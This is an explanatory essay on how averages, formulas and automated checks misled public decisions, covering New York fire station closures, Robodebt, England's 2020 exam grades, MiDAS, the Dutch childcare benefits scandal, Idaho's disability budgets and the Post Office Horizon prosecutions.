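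For a district of four square miles with four companies, the formula gives an average distance of 0.5 × √(4/4), or 0.5 miles. Closing one company raises it to 0.5 × √(4/3), or 0.58 miles, an increase of about 15 percent. If the district had sixteen companies, closing one would raise the average by only 3 percent. The formula therefore makes closures look least harmful where stations are closest together.

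The result also depends on counting only available companies, not those already at a fire. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* therefore subtracts the average number of busy companies, which is the number of alarms per hour multiplied by the company-hours each alarm takes. If the district gets two alarms an hour and each occupies one company for an hour, two of its four companies are busy on average.

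| Companies busy on average | Average distance with four companies | Average distance after closing one | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 miles | 0.58 miles | 15% |
| 1 | 0.58 miles | 0.71 miles | 22% |
| 2 | 0.71 miles | 1.00 miles | 41% |

Closing the same station does nearly three times as much harm, in percentage terms, when half the companies are out. The RAND team knew this and corrected for it, but an average still understates how bad the worst hours are. Alarms in New York peaked in the evening, while the number of companies on duty stayed the same around the clock. The team devised several ways to match staffing to demand, but the firefighters' union defeated them all.

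Distance is also only a proxy for travel time. Researchers took stopwatches onto fire engines to time the trips, though firefighters threw some of the stopwatches against the station walls. The results supported a model in which an engine on a short trip speeds up for half the way and brakes for the rest, so that travel time grows with the square root of the distance. On such a trip, a 15 percent increase in distance adds only about 7 percent to the time. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* also reports that traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on average speed. That may well be true on average, but the effects could still be larger on a particular avenue at rush hour.

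The formula contains nothing about the fire itself. Another RAND study, *Fire Severity and Response Distance*, looked at the share of fires that had destroyed more than 15 percent of a building's contents when the first crews arrived. In wood-frame and other non-fireproof buildings, this share typically rose by about 5 percent for each additional mile. On that evidence, the extra 0.08 miles in the first example would hardly matter. But a fire's size on arrival does not show how long the crew would need, how soon a second company could join them, or whether the fire would spread next door.

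### How the city used it

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less likely to be serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, a 1975 article, puts the project's savings at more than $5 million a year.

By 1974 New York was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. The fire department used RAND's models to look for the closures that would do the least harm. Analysts first estimated the effects with the square-root law, and later with the firehouse-siting model, a computerised map of alarm boxes and stations. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. The union and the affected neighbourhoods sued, and the analysis helped the city win. This fits the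 historian Theodore Porter's view that officials favour numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement.

Green and Kolesar call response time "the key proxy" for the department's performance. Thomson (2012), a fire-service consultant writing in the magazine Fire Engineering, quotes the 1975 article's admission that the researchers only presumed that faster arrival would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

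The presumption is sensible for any single building, since a faster response can only help, but it can mislead someone comparing neighbourhoods. Thomson points out that New York had put extra stations where there were many fires, so those neighbourhoods had short response times. A planner who assumes that a short response time means spare protection will tend to take fire companies away from the neighbourhoods with the most fires. Unlike the problem with the body count, this one doesn't require anyone to falsify a number.

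As a safeguard, the modellers compared response times only among areas of similar hazard. This should have helped, but it could work only as well as their hazard categories. Thomson finds that 27 of the 35 companies cut in the 1970s were in the areas with the greatest need for protection. Green and Kolesar give a different total, so the number of closures depends on the source and its counting method.

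### Did the closures burn the Bronx?

Deborah and Roderick Wallace, whom Thomson places at Columbia University, spent years arguing that the closures were a disaster. They objected that the modellers had judged fire protection by calculated travel times instead of deaths, injuries and damage, and had checked their formulas only against their own simulation. They also argued that the cuts had set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighbourhood to the next. In 1980 their *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* questioned the modellers' competence and professional responsibility. The modellers' *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* complained that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had been making for more than three years, and that the article they were answering barely mentioned New York.

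The journalist Joe Flood brought the argument to a wider audience in his 2010 book, *The Fires*. He blames poor data, an implausible treatment of traffic, and officials who bent the results to spare neighbourhoods with political influence. Green and Kolesar partly agree about the politics, writing that some of the considerations behind the closures were "overtly political", but they maintain that the models were influential.

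The complaint about testing is overstated. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked the law against real measurements as well as simulations, and the stopwatch experiment timed real engines. But the Wallaces were right to criticize the choice of measure. These tests showed that the formulas predicted distances and travel times, but they did not show that a closure would cause no deaths.

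Their claim about the epidemic is much harder to assess. The closures cannot have started the surge in fires, because alarms had nearly doubled four years before the first company closed. The neighbourhoods that burned were also losing residents, and landlords were abandoning buildings there. According to Green and Kolesar, some struggling business owners set fire to their own premises for the insurance. In 1975 the city also cut crews in the surviving companies, from five firefighters to four on an engine and from six to five on a ladder truck.

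Closures could still have made things worse. A fire that burns longer ties up its crews longer, leaving fewer companies for the next alarm, and the busy-company table shows how quickly distances then grow. Counting fires in the places that lost stations can't show how large this effect was, because those places had many other problems. A convincing estimate would have to compare neighbourhoods that lost a company with neighbourhoods that did not but had similar levels of fires, poverty and abandonment.

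New York was running out of money and would almost certainly have closed fire stations even without the models. The models influenced which ones closed and made the choices easier to defend. Nobody knows whether fire chiefs or politicians would have chosen better on their own, and the chiefs had no tested method either.

In 2003, after the crisis had ended, Mayor Michael Bloomberg used the siting model to support closing six more firehouses. The fire commissioner told the City Council that three months of data had confirmed the model's predictions. Three months is long enough to measure response times, but deaths are too rare to learn much about in that time.

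When Green and Kolesar visited the department's planners, they found that the model no longer weighted response times by the number of fires. Suppose one alarm box gets 90 fires a year and another gets 10, and closing a station would add a minute to the response at one of them. The unweighted average rises by 30 seconds in either case, while the weighted average rises by 54 seconds if the delay is at the busy box and by 6 seconds if it is at the quiet one. The original program could apply these weights, but nobody at the department understood the old code well enough to restore it, so the analysts adjusted the results by hand.

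## Averages and fraud flags turned into verdicts on individuals

New York's planners used average travel times to compare districts, and nobody claimed that an average described any particular fire. Other officials have applied group figures to individual people. Australia's welfare department divided a person's yearly pay evenly into fortnights and treated the result as what that person had earned in each one. England's exam regulator graded pupils largely by how earlier pupils at their school had done. In Michigan and the Netherlands, fraud warnings about claims often replaced the investigations they should have prompted.

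### Robodebt: a year's pay spread evenly

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated process, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, because the law tied each fortnight's benefit to that fortnight's income. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one total for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department divided the yearly total equally among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported, and demanded money back unless the person could show otherwise.

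Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the next 13 with no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the benefit be A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
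| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | none claimed | A$125 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,525, and the department's 10 percent penalty would bring the demand to A$6,077.50. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging also understates the person's income in the first half of the year, but they claimed no benefit then, so no underpayment offsets the debt.

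Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight throughout the period the employer reported. People who need benefits are less likely than most to earn that way. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment, Murphy (2021) pointed out that their work is often casual, part-time or intermittent. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for a later royal commission, had warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

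### From a query to a debt

The department had been matching its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to the royal commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers manually reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if that did not settle the matter, require the employer to say exactly what it had paid and when. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement that the result was accurate.

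Under Robodebt, the department kept the matching but dropped most of the reviewing. It identified 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a week, opening as many cases each week as its officers had once reviewed in a year.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt. The letter gave an income total and the employer's dates, and told people to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or couldn't document their pay, the department used the average. It could also use the average if they did reply, because many people correctly confirmed the yearly total without being warned that the department would then average it.

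People often could not prove what they had actually earned. Reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people had made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that most cases would be decided by averaging. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

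To charge the 10 percent penalty lawfully, the department also needed evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, which an average does not provide. The overview found no sign that anyone had considered this. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see what they had to rebut.

The commission described the automation as business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt saved money mainly by removing the compliance officers who would have seen that someone had lost a job in December and known at once that the average was wrong.

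### What the courts and inquiries found

In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, as part of a settlement between the government and a recipient named Deanna Amato, that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt. The government stopped raising debts that way the same month and promised refunds in 2020. According to Murphy's 2021 judgment, the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

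Some people who received letters had been overpaid, and when the department recalculated their debts from proper evidence, a few owed at least as much as it had collected. Nobody knows how many of the debts a check against payslips would have confirmed, or how many of those would have been large enough to be worth collecting.

Murphy approved a first settlement of A$112 million and considered whether officials had known they were breaking the law. The evidence then available did not show that they had, and he recalled the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, obtained documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, had warned that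 averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. The scheme then continued through nearly three years of public criticism.

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development. It did not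 refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions made to it are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

The new documents also led to more compensation. In June 2026 Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid money on an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence. Those who were pursued but paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show they suffered a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives and others close to someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if the debt materially contributed to the death. The administrators expect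 to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so the compensation averages roughly A$3,800 each before deductions. The deductions include A$35 million that Beach awarded to the company that funded the litigation. That amount is still in dispute, and *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the company had appealed. In September Parliament passed a bill to stop the payments from reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but SBS News puts the scheme's cost to the government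 at more than A$2.4 billion.

### England's 2020 exam grades

Robodebt averaged a person's own income over time. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used averages of other people's results.

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of Covid-19. These included A-levels, which pupils take at about 18 and which largely decide their university places. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to keep national results similar to those of earlier years, but the teachers' predictions were much too generous for that. Teachers predicted that about 38 percent of A-level grades would be an A or the top grade, A*, compared with about 25 percent in 2019.

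Ofqual therefore worked out how many of each grade a school should get in each subject. Its technical report of August 2020 gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

*P* = (1 − *r*) × *C* + *r* × (*C* + *q* − *p*)

- *P* is the percentage of this year's class that should get a given grade.
- *C* is the percentage of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject in recent years, normally 2017 to 2019.
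- *q* is the percentage of this year's class that would be expected to get it, judging by their exam results at 16.
- *p* is the same expectation for the earlier classes.
- *r* is the share of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

The formula simplifies to *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*). A class starts with its school's past results and moves up or down only if its pupils did better or worse at 16 than earlier pupils did.

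For example, a physics class of 20 might be at a school where nobody has had an A* for three years, so *C* is 0. Exam results at 16 suggest that 6 percent of this class should get one, compared with 4 percent of the earlier classes, and Ofqual has records for 90 percent of the pupils. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 × (6 − 4), or 1.8 percent of the class, which is about a third of one pupil and rounds to zero. The pupils' exam results alone would have given 6 percent, or 1.2 pupils.

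The ranking then determined who got which grade, so the strongest pupil in this class would probably get an A. Ofqual made a final national adjustment to the grade boundaries, which could help someone just below one, but nothing in the calculation could distinguish a brilliant top-ranked pupil from an ordinary one.

The method was also unreliable for small classes, where one or two pupils can change the percentages substantially. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades for classes of five or fewer and combined them with the method's results for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sound, but the result was unfair because the teachers' grades were generous and private schools had more small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2 points at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

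When pupils got their results on 13 August, 39.1 percent of A-level grades in England, about 280,000, were lower than teachers had predicted, and only 2.2 percent were higher. Pupils could not appeal on the ground that they were better than the formula allowed. After four days of protests, the government gave in and let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

Ofqual had a reasonable case that its results were more realistic overall than the teachers' predictions. When it tested the formula on 2019's pupils, about 60 percent in a typical subject got the grade they had earned in the exam. That figure overstates how accurate the formula could be in 2020, because the test ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which nobody had that year. Ordinary exams are imperfect too. In 2018 Ofqual had estimated that a grade had about a 96 percent chance of matching the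 one a senior examiner would give in maths, but only about a 52 percent chance in combined English language and literature. But an examiner's error does not depend on which school a pupil attends, and the pupil has at least sat the exam. A formula can reproduce the national results almost perfectly and still give tens of thousands of people the wrong grade, and Williamson's direction had covered only the national results.

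### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Fraud detection has an additional problem because fraud usually has a low base rate, meaning that few of the people examined have committed it. A false positive is someone the tool flags who hasn't committed fraud.

Suppose 2 percent of claimants are committing fraud. A tool flags 90 percent of them, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claimants. Among 10,000 people:

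- 200 are committing fraud, and the tool flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 are honest, and the tool flags 490 of them.

The tool correctly classifies 95 percent of honest claimants and 90 percent of fraudulent ones, but only 180 of the 670 people it flags, about 27 percent, are committing fraud. An official who treats every flag as proof will be wrong nearly three times out of four.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fraud the tool detects and *f* the share of honest people it flags, then

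share of flagged people who are fraudulent = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

| Base rate of fraud | Share of flagged people who are fraudulent |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 89% |

The tool is equally accurate in every row. But a tool that worked well on suspicious files, 30 percent of which were fraudulent, would do very badly on the whole population of claimants. Officials who extend a fraud check from the worst files to everyone, as Australian officials did, are therefore using it outside its tested range, even if they don't change the code.

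A flag is still a good reason to look at the file, since in the example it raises the chance of fraud from 2 percent to 27 percent. If an investigator then examines the 670 flagged people independently, with the same error rates as the tool, the second check will flag 162 of the 180 fraudulent claimants and about 25 of the 490 honest ones. About 87 percent of the people flagged twice will be fraudulent. The second check helps this much only if the investigator looks at new evidence, because merely reading the flag and agreeing with it adds no information.

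### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The program compared what unemployed people told the agency with what employers reported, and until August 2015 it could turn a mismatch into a finding of fraud with no human involved.

One of MiDAS's rules had the same flaw as Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose someone earns $7,800 in the first six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would assign $600 to every week, so the claimant would appear to have hidden $600 a week while drawing benefits.

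The agency then sent claimants a questionnaire without explaining what had raised the suspicion. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and had them choose from a list of reasons for claiming, which included needing the money. They had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had found work and stopped claiming. If a claimant didn't answer or ticked the wrong reason, the program recorded fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal.

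Michigan's penalties were among the harshest in the United States. Anyone found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest at 12 percent a year. In the example, seven weeks at the state's maximum weekly benefit of $362 comes to $2,534. The penalty could add $10,136, for a total of $12,670 before interest. The agency could collect the debt by taking wages and tax refunds.

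The agency later reviewed its decisions, initially examining 22,427 automated fraud findings and reversing 93 percent of them. Robert Charette reported the final figures in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. Of 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone, 85 percent were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. The agency was checking for fraud, so some of those claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake.

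A detector does not have to be absurdly bad for this many of its flags to be wrong. If 2 percent of claimants committed fraud, a tool that caught 90 percent of them and also flagged about one in ten honest claimants would be wrong in 85 percent of its flags. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has published the real base rate, but a program that averages quarterly wages could easily misjudge one honest claimant in ten. The larger failure was skipping the second check. Cases with some human involvement had a lower error rate, though they may have been different to begin with, and their 44 percent error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

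The agency agreed to stop the fully automated findings when it settled a federal lawsuit in 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, in Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency, that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their money without due process. The state settled that case for $20 million a few months later.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later that they qualified. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. Unlike MiDAS, this was a statistical model, trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each application, and every month officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials did not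 learn why an application had scored highly.

The inputs included income, family circumstances and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign residents could claim if they lived in the country lawfully, so citizenship was at best a proxy for lawful residence, which the authority could check directly. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

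Nationality can also seem to predict errors when it doesn't. Two groups of 1,000 applicants might each have mistakes in 10 percent of applications. If officials check half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on those totals, with every unchecked application counted as correct, will rate the first group as five times as risky. It will then flag more of that group for checking, and officials will find more mistakes there.

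The consequences of a check did the most damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Suppose a family had a bill of €13,500, of which the benefit covered €12,000 and the family owed €1,500. If the parents could prove they had paid only €1,400, a proportional rule would ask them to return about €89, but the authority would demand the full €12,000. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

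More than 40,000 parents have since qualified for compensation, which starts at €30,000. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

### Software, law and policy

Many people who have studied these cases think that harsh law and policy caused most of the harm and that the software has become convenient to blame. The Dutch case is the best support for this view. The full-recovery rule was the tax authority's reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. For some of the worst-treated families, the trouble did not come from a risk score. In 2014 officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because they all used one childminding agency that officials suspected of fraud. The parliamentary committee blamed ministers, Parliament and the courts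 as well as the tax authority.

The other cases partly fit this view. Michigan's legislature set the fourfold penalty, and a minister told Ofqual to protect the national distribution of grades. In Australia, a clerk could have done the averaging by hand, and the officials who left the averaging out of the Cabinet proposal knew far more than was built into the program.

But law and policy mainly affected how much a wrong finding harmed each person. The total harm also depended on how many people an agency wrongly accused and how many of those errors went uncorrected, and automation greatly increased both. Australian officers had averaged incomes for years without causing a national disaster, because they handled 20,000 selected files a year and spoke to the people concerned. Once the letters went out at 20,000 a week, officers could not have spoken to every recipient. The division between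 policy and software is rather artificial here, because ministers wanted savings that depended on skipping those conversations, so their policy was to use the software without the officers.

How much of the harm came from the tool and how much from the rules therefore differs from case to case. If the Dutch authority had picked families at random, the recovery rule would still have ruined many of them, though a smaller share would have been foreign or poorer families. If Michigan had kept its penalties but required an investigator to establish intent, most of the roughly 34,000 false findings that the computer made alone would probably not have happened. With milder penalties, the people accused would have owed less but would still have been falsely accused.

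### Idaho's disability budgets

People can contest a wrong figure only if they can find out how an agency produced it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about how the system behaved. Among finished cases, challengers with at least partial evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart cautions that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring, since lawyers prefer cases where they already have evidence. Few cases without evidence had finished, and another 17 were still unresolved. The results are consistent with what happened in Idaho, but we can't conclude from them that disclosure wins cases.

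Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a formula turned the assessment into a yearly budget. Around 2011, many people's budgets fell sharply although their needs had not changed. The state's notices gave the new amount without showing how it was calculated, and when people asked, officials said the formula was a trade secret.

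Several of those affected sued in K.W. v. Armstrong, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho. The court ordered the state to hand over the formula, which allowed the plaintiffs' experts to examine it. Richard Eppink, the plaintiffs' lawyer, later described what the experts found. The state had built the formula from records of past spending but had discarded about two-thirds of them because they contained data-entry errors or made no sense. The state's own testing had found that the formula gave disproportionate results for different parts of Idaho, and nobody had explained why. The formula's design also contained basic statistical errors.

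A single budget letter showed none of this. If a person objected that the amount was too low, the state could answer that the formula had calculated it. In March 2016 the federal judge, Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the state had violated the participants' right to due process. In a settlement the following year covering about 4,000 people, Idaho agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets and to give participants the information they needed to challenge their budgets.

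## Accounting software as proof of guilt: the Post Office's Horizon

The people who challenged Idaho's budget formula won after a court made the state hand it over. In Britain, the Post Office used figures from an accounting program called Horizon to prosecute people who ran its branches, and did so for about fifteen years. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept the records of the program's faults. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

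### From a duplicate entry to a debt

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices. They are self-employed, often keep a shop on the same premises, and work under a contract with the Post Office. From 1999 they had Horizon terminals on their counters. Horizon recorded each transaction, such as a stamp sold or a pension paid out, and computed the cash the branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

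The sub-postmaster then counted the cash. If the count was below the expected figure, the difference was a shortfall. The amount alone did not show whether the cause was theft, a miscount, too much change given to a customer, or a wrong entry in Horizon's own records.

One such wrong entry came to light in October 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. The sub-postmistress was moving £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch, a part-time counter in another village. A screen that should have closed stayed open, and each time she pressed Enter, Horizon recorded the same £8,000 again. It recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so the outreach branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The High Court judge Peter Fraser described this bug in his Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, part of a case brought against the Post Office by 555 people, most of them sub-postmasters. Fujitsu had traced 112 occurrences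 in 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected most of them at the time without finding the cause.

Another bug described in the judgment is named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. In the first version of Horizon, the terminals in a branch kept copies of one another's records. Sometimes a terminal stopped exchanging updates with the rest. A clerk could then accept a transfer of cash at one terminal and accept it again at another, which had no record of the first entry. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in 2006 that the problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu fixed it in March 2006.

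The standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for any their assistants caused. In practice the Post Office demanded payment of shortfalls without showing what had caused them. Fraser held in an earlier judgment, in March 2019, that the contract did not entitle it to do so.

Sub-postmasters also had little chance to object. They had to declare their accounts at the end of each accounting period before the branch could start the next. From 2005, their main on-screen options for dealing with a shortfall were to pay it at once or to "settle centrally", which the Post Office treated as accepting the debt. There was no button for disputing the figure, so they had to ring a helpline if they disagreed. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang it 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and in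 2007 the judge ruled that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. Castleton had no lawyer at the trial and lost. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

### From a debt to a crime

Many sub-postmasters could not pay the shortfall, or hoped the error would correct itself. They could keep the branch open by declaring the cash figure Horizon showed instead of the one they had counted. But signing that declaration exposed them to a charge of false accounting, dishonestly falsifying a record for gain or to cause a loss. When auditors counted the cash, they found less than the sub-postmaster had declared. The Post Office employed the investigators and brought most of the prosecutions itself, although it was also the supposed victim.

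The Post Office often charged sub-postmasters with theft as well as false accounting. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmistress in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and saw it double. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing about £36,000, though its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge after she agreed to plead guilty to false accounting and repay the money. In cases like this, a false shortfall counted against the sub-postmaster twice, as evidence that money was missing and as the reason for a false declaration that made them look dishonest.

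The Post Office usually defended Horizon by saying that it handled millions of transactions and was hardly ever wrong. Even if true, this did not show that a particular shortfall was real. Suppose 14,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and a bug creates a serious false shortfall in one account in 5,000. There would be about 34 false shortfalls a year. The Post Office brought around 700 prosecutions between 1999 and 2015, or roughly 45 a year. The 1 in 5,000 rate is invented, but the example shows that a program could be right 99.98 percent of the time and still account for a large part of the Post Office's prosecutions. As with fraud flags, the chance that a shortfall meant theft also depends on how often sub-postmasters steal, and the Post Office had no independent measure of that.

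The Post Office also maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could change the branch's accounts, which left the sub-postmaster and staff as the only suspects. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that this was wrong. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that in the first version of Horizon an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch. There is little evidence that these changes caused many shortfalls. Remote access mattered mainly because it undermined the argument that someone in the branch must have caused any loss.

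Fraser concluded that the first version, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The replacement was better but still had significant faults for years. He compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

### Capture

The Post Office had a faulty accounting program before Horizon. During the 1990s many branches used Capture, which ran on a single computer in the branch. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said that Capture relied on floppy disks that became corrupted, and that the program itself was wrong (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Kroll, a firm the government hired to investigate, had concluded in 2024 that there was a reasonable likelihood that Capture had created false shortfalls.

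Beamish thought fewer than 30 convictions were involved. The government has agreed to compensate people affected by Capture, but it has left the convictions to the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. The Post Office opposed the first case to go to the Court of Appeal. The woman convicted in that case had died, and her elderly husband was left waiting for the result. In November 2026 the Court of Appeal received a third Capture conviction to review, according to a headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

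### The law before and after 2000

The Capture cases are also useful for judging the law, because for most of the 1990s prosecutors had to do more to use computer evidence than they did in the Horizon years. The Ministry of Justice sets out the change in a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a document produced by a computer as evidence of any fact in it unless two things were shown:

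- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate.
- The computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or any fault had not affected the document.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on changes to the law, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It argued that most computer errors are either obvious or come from wrong data, which section 69 did nothing to prevent. This did not describe the duplicate entries in Horizon, where both the data and the total looked normal, though it may have been a fair description of a machine that either prints a receipt or jams.

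Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts instead applied the presumption of reliability, under which a court takes a computer to have been working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The prosecution still has to prove guilt, but it does not have to prove that the computer was working unless the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty.

Sub-postmasters could say that the figures were wrong, but to show why, they usually needed Fujitsu's records, such as its log of known errors. Even the 555 claimants in the group action, who had specialist lawyers and outside funding, had to fight the Post Office for access to that log.

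The Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra for stealing about £74,000 from a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers and their computer expert repeatedly asked for fault records and other data that would let them test Horizon, but the trial went ahead without much of it. In late September 2010 a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had written a report on a newly discovered bug that made a branch's accounts disagree with the Post Office's central ones. A Post Office lawyer received the report on 8 October, three days before the trial opened, but the defence never did. Jenkins gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. After the verdict, the same lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

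### What it cost and who knew

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published Volume 1 of its final report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had considered suicide, and 10 of them had attempted it. Families and the Post Office also told it about 13 people who may have killed themselves because of Horizon. Williams could not say that Horizon had caused all 13 deaths, but considered it a real possibility. Others lost homes, marriages and businesses, or were shunned by neighbours who thought they had robbed pensioners. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the volume was published.

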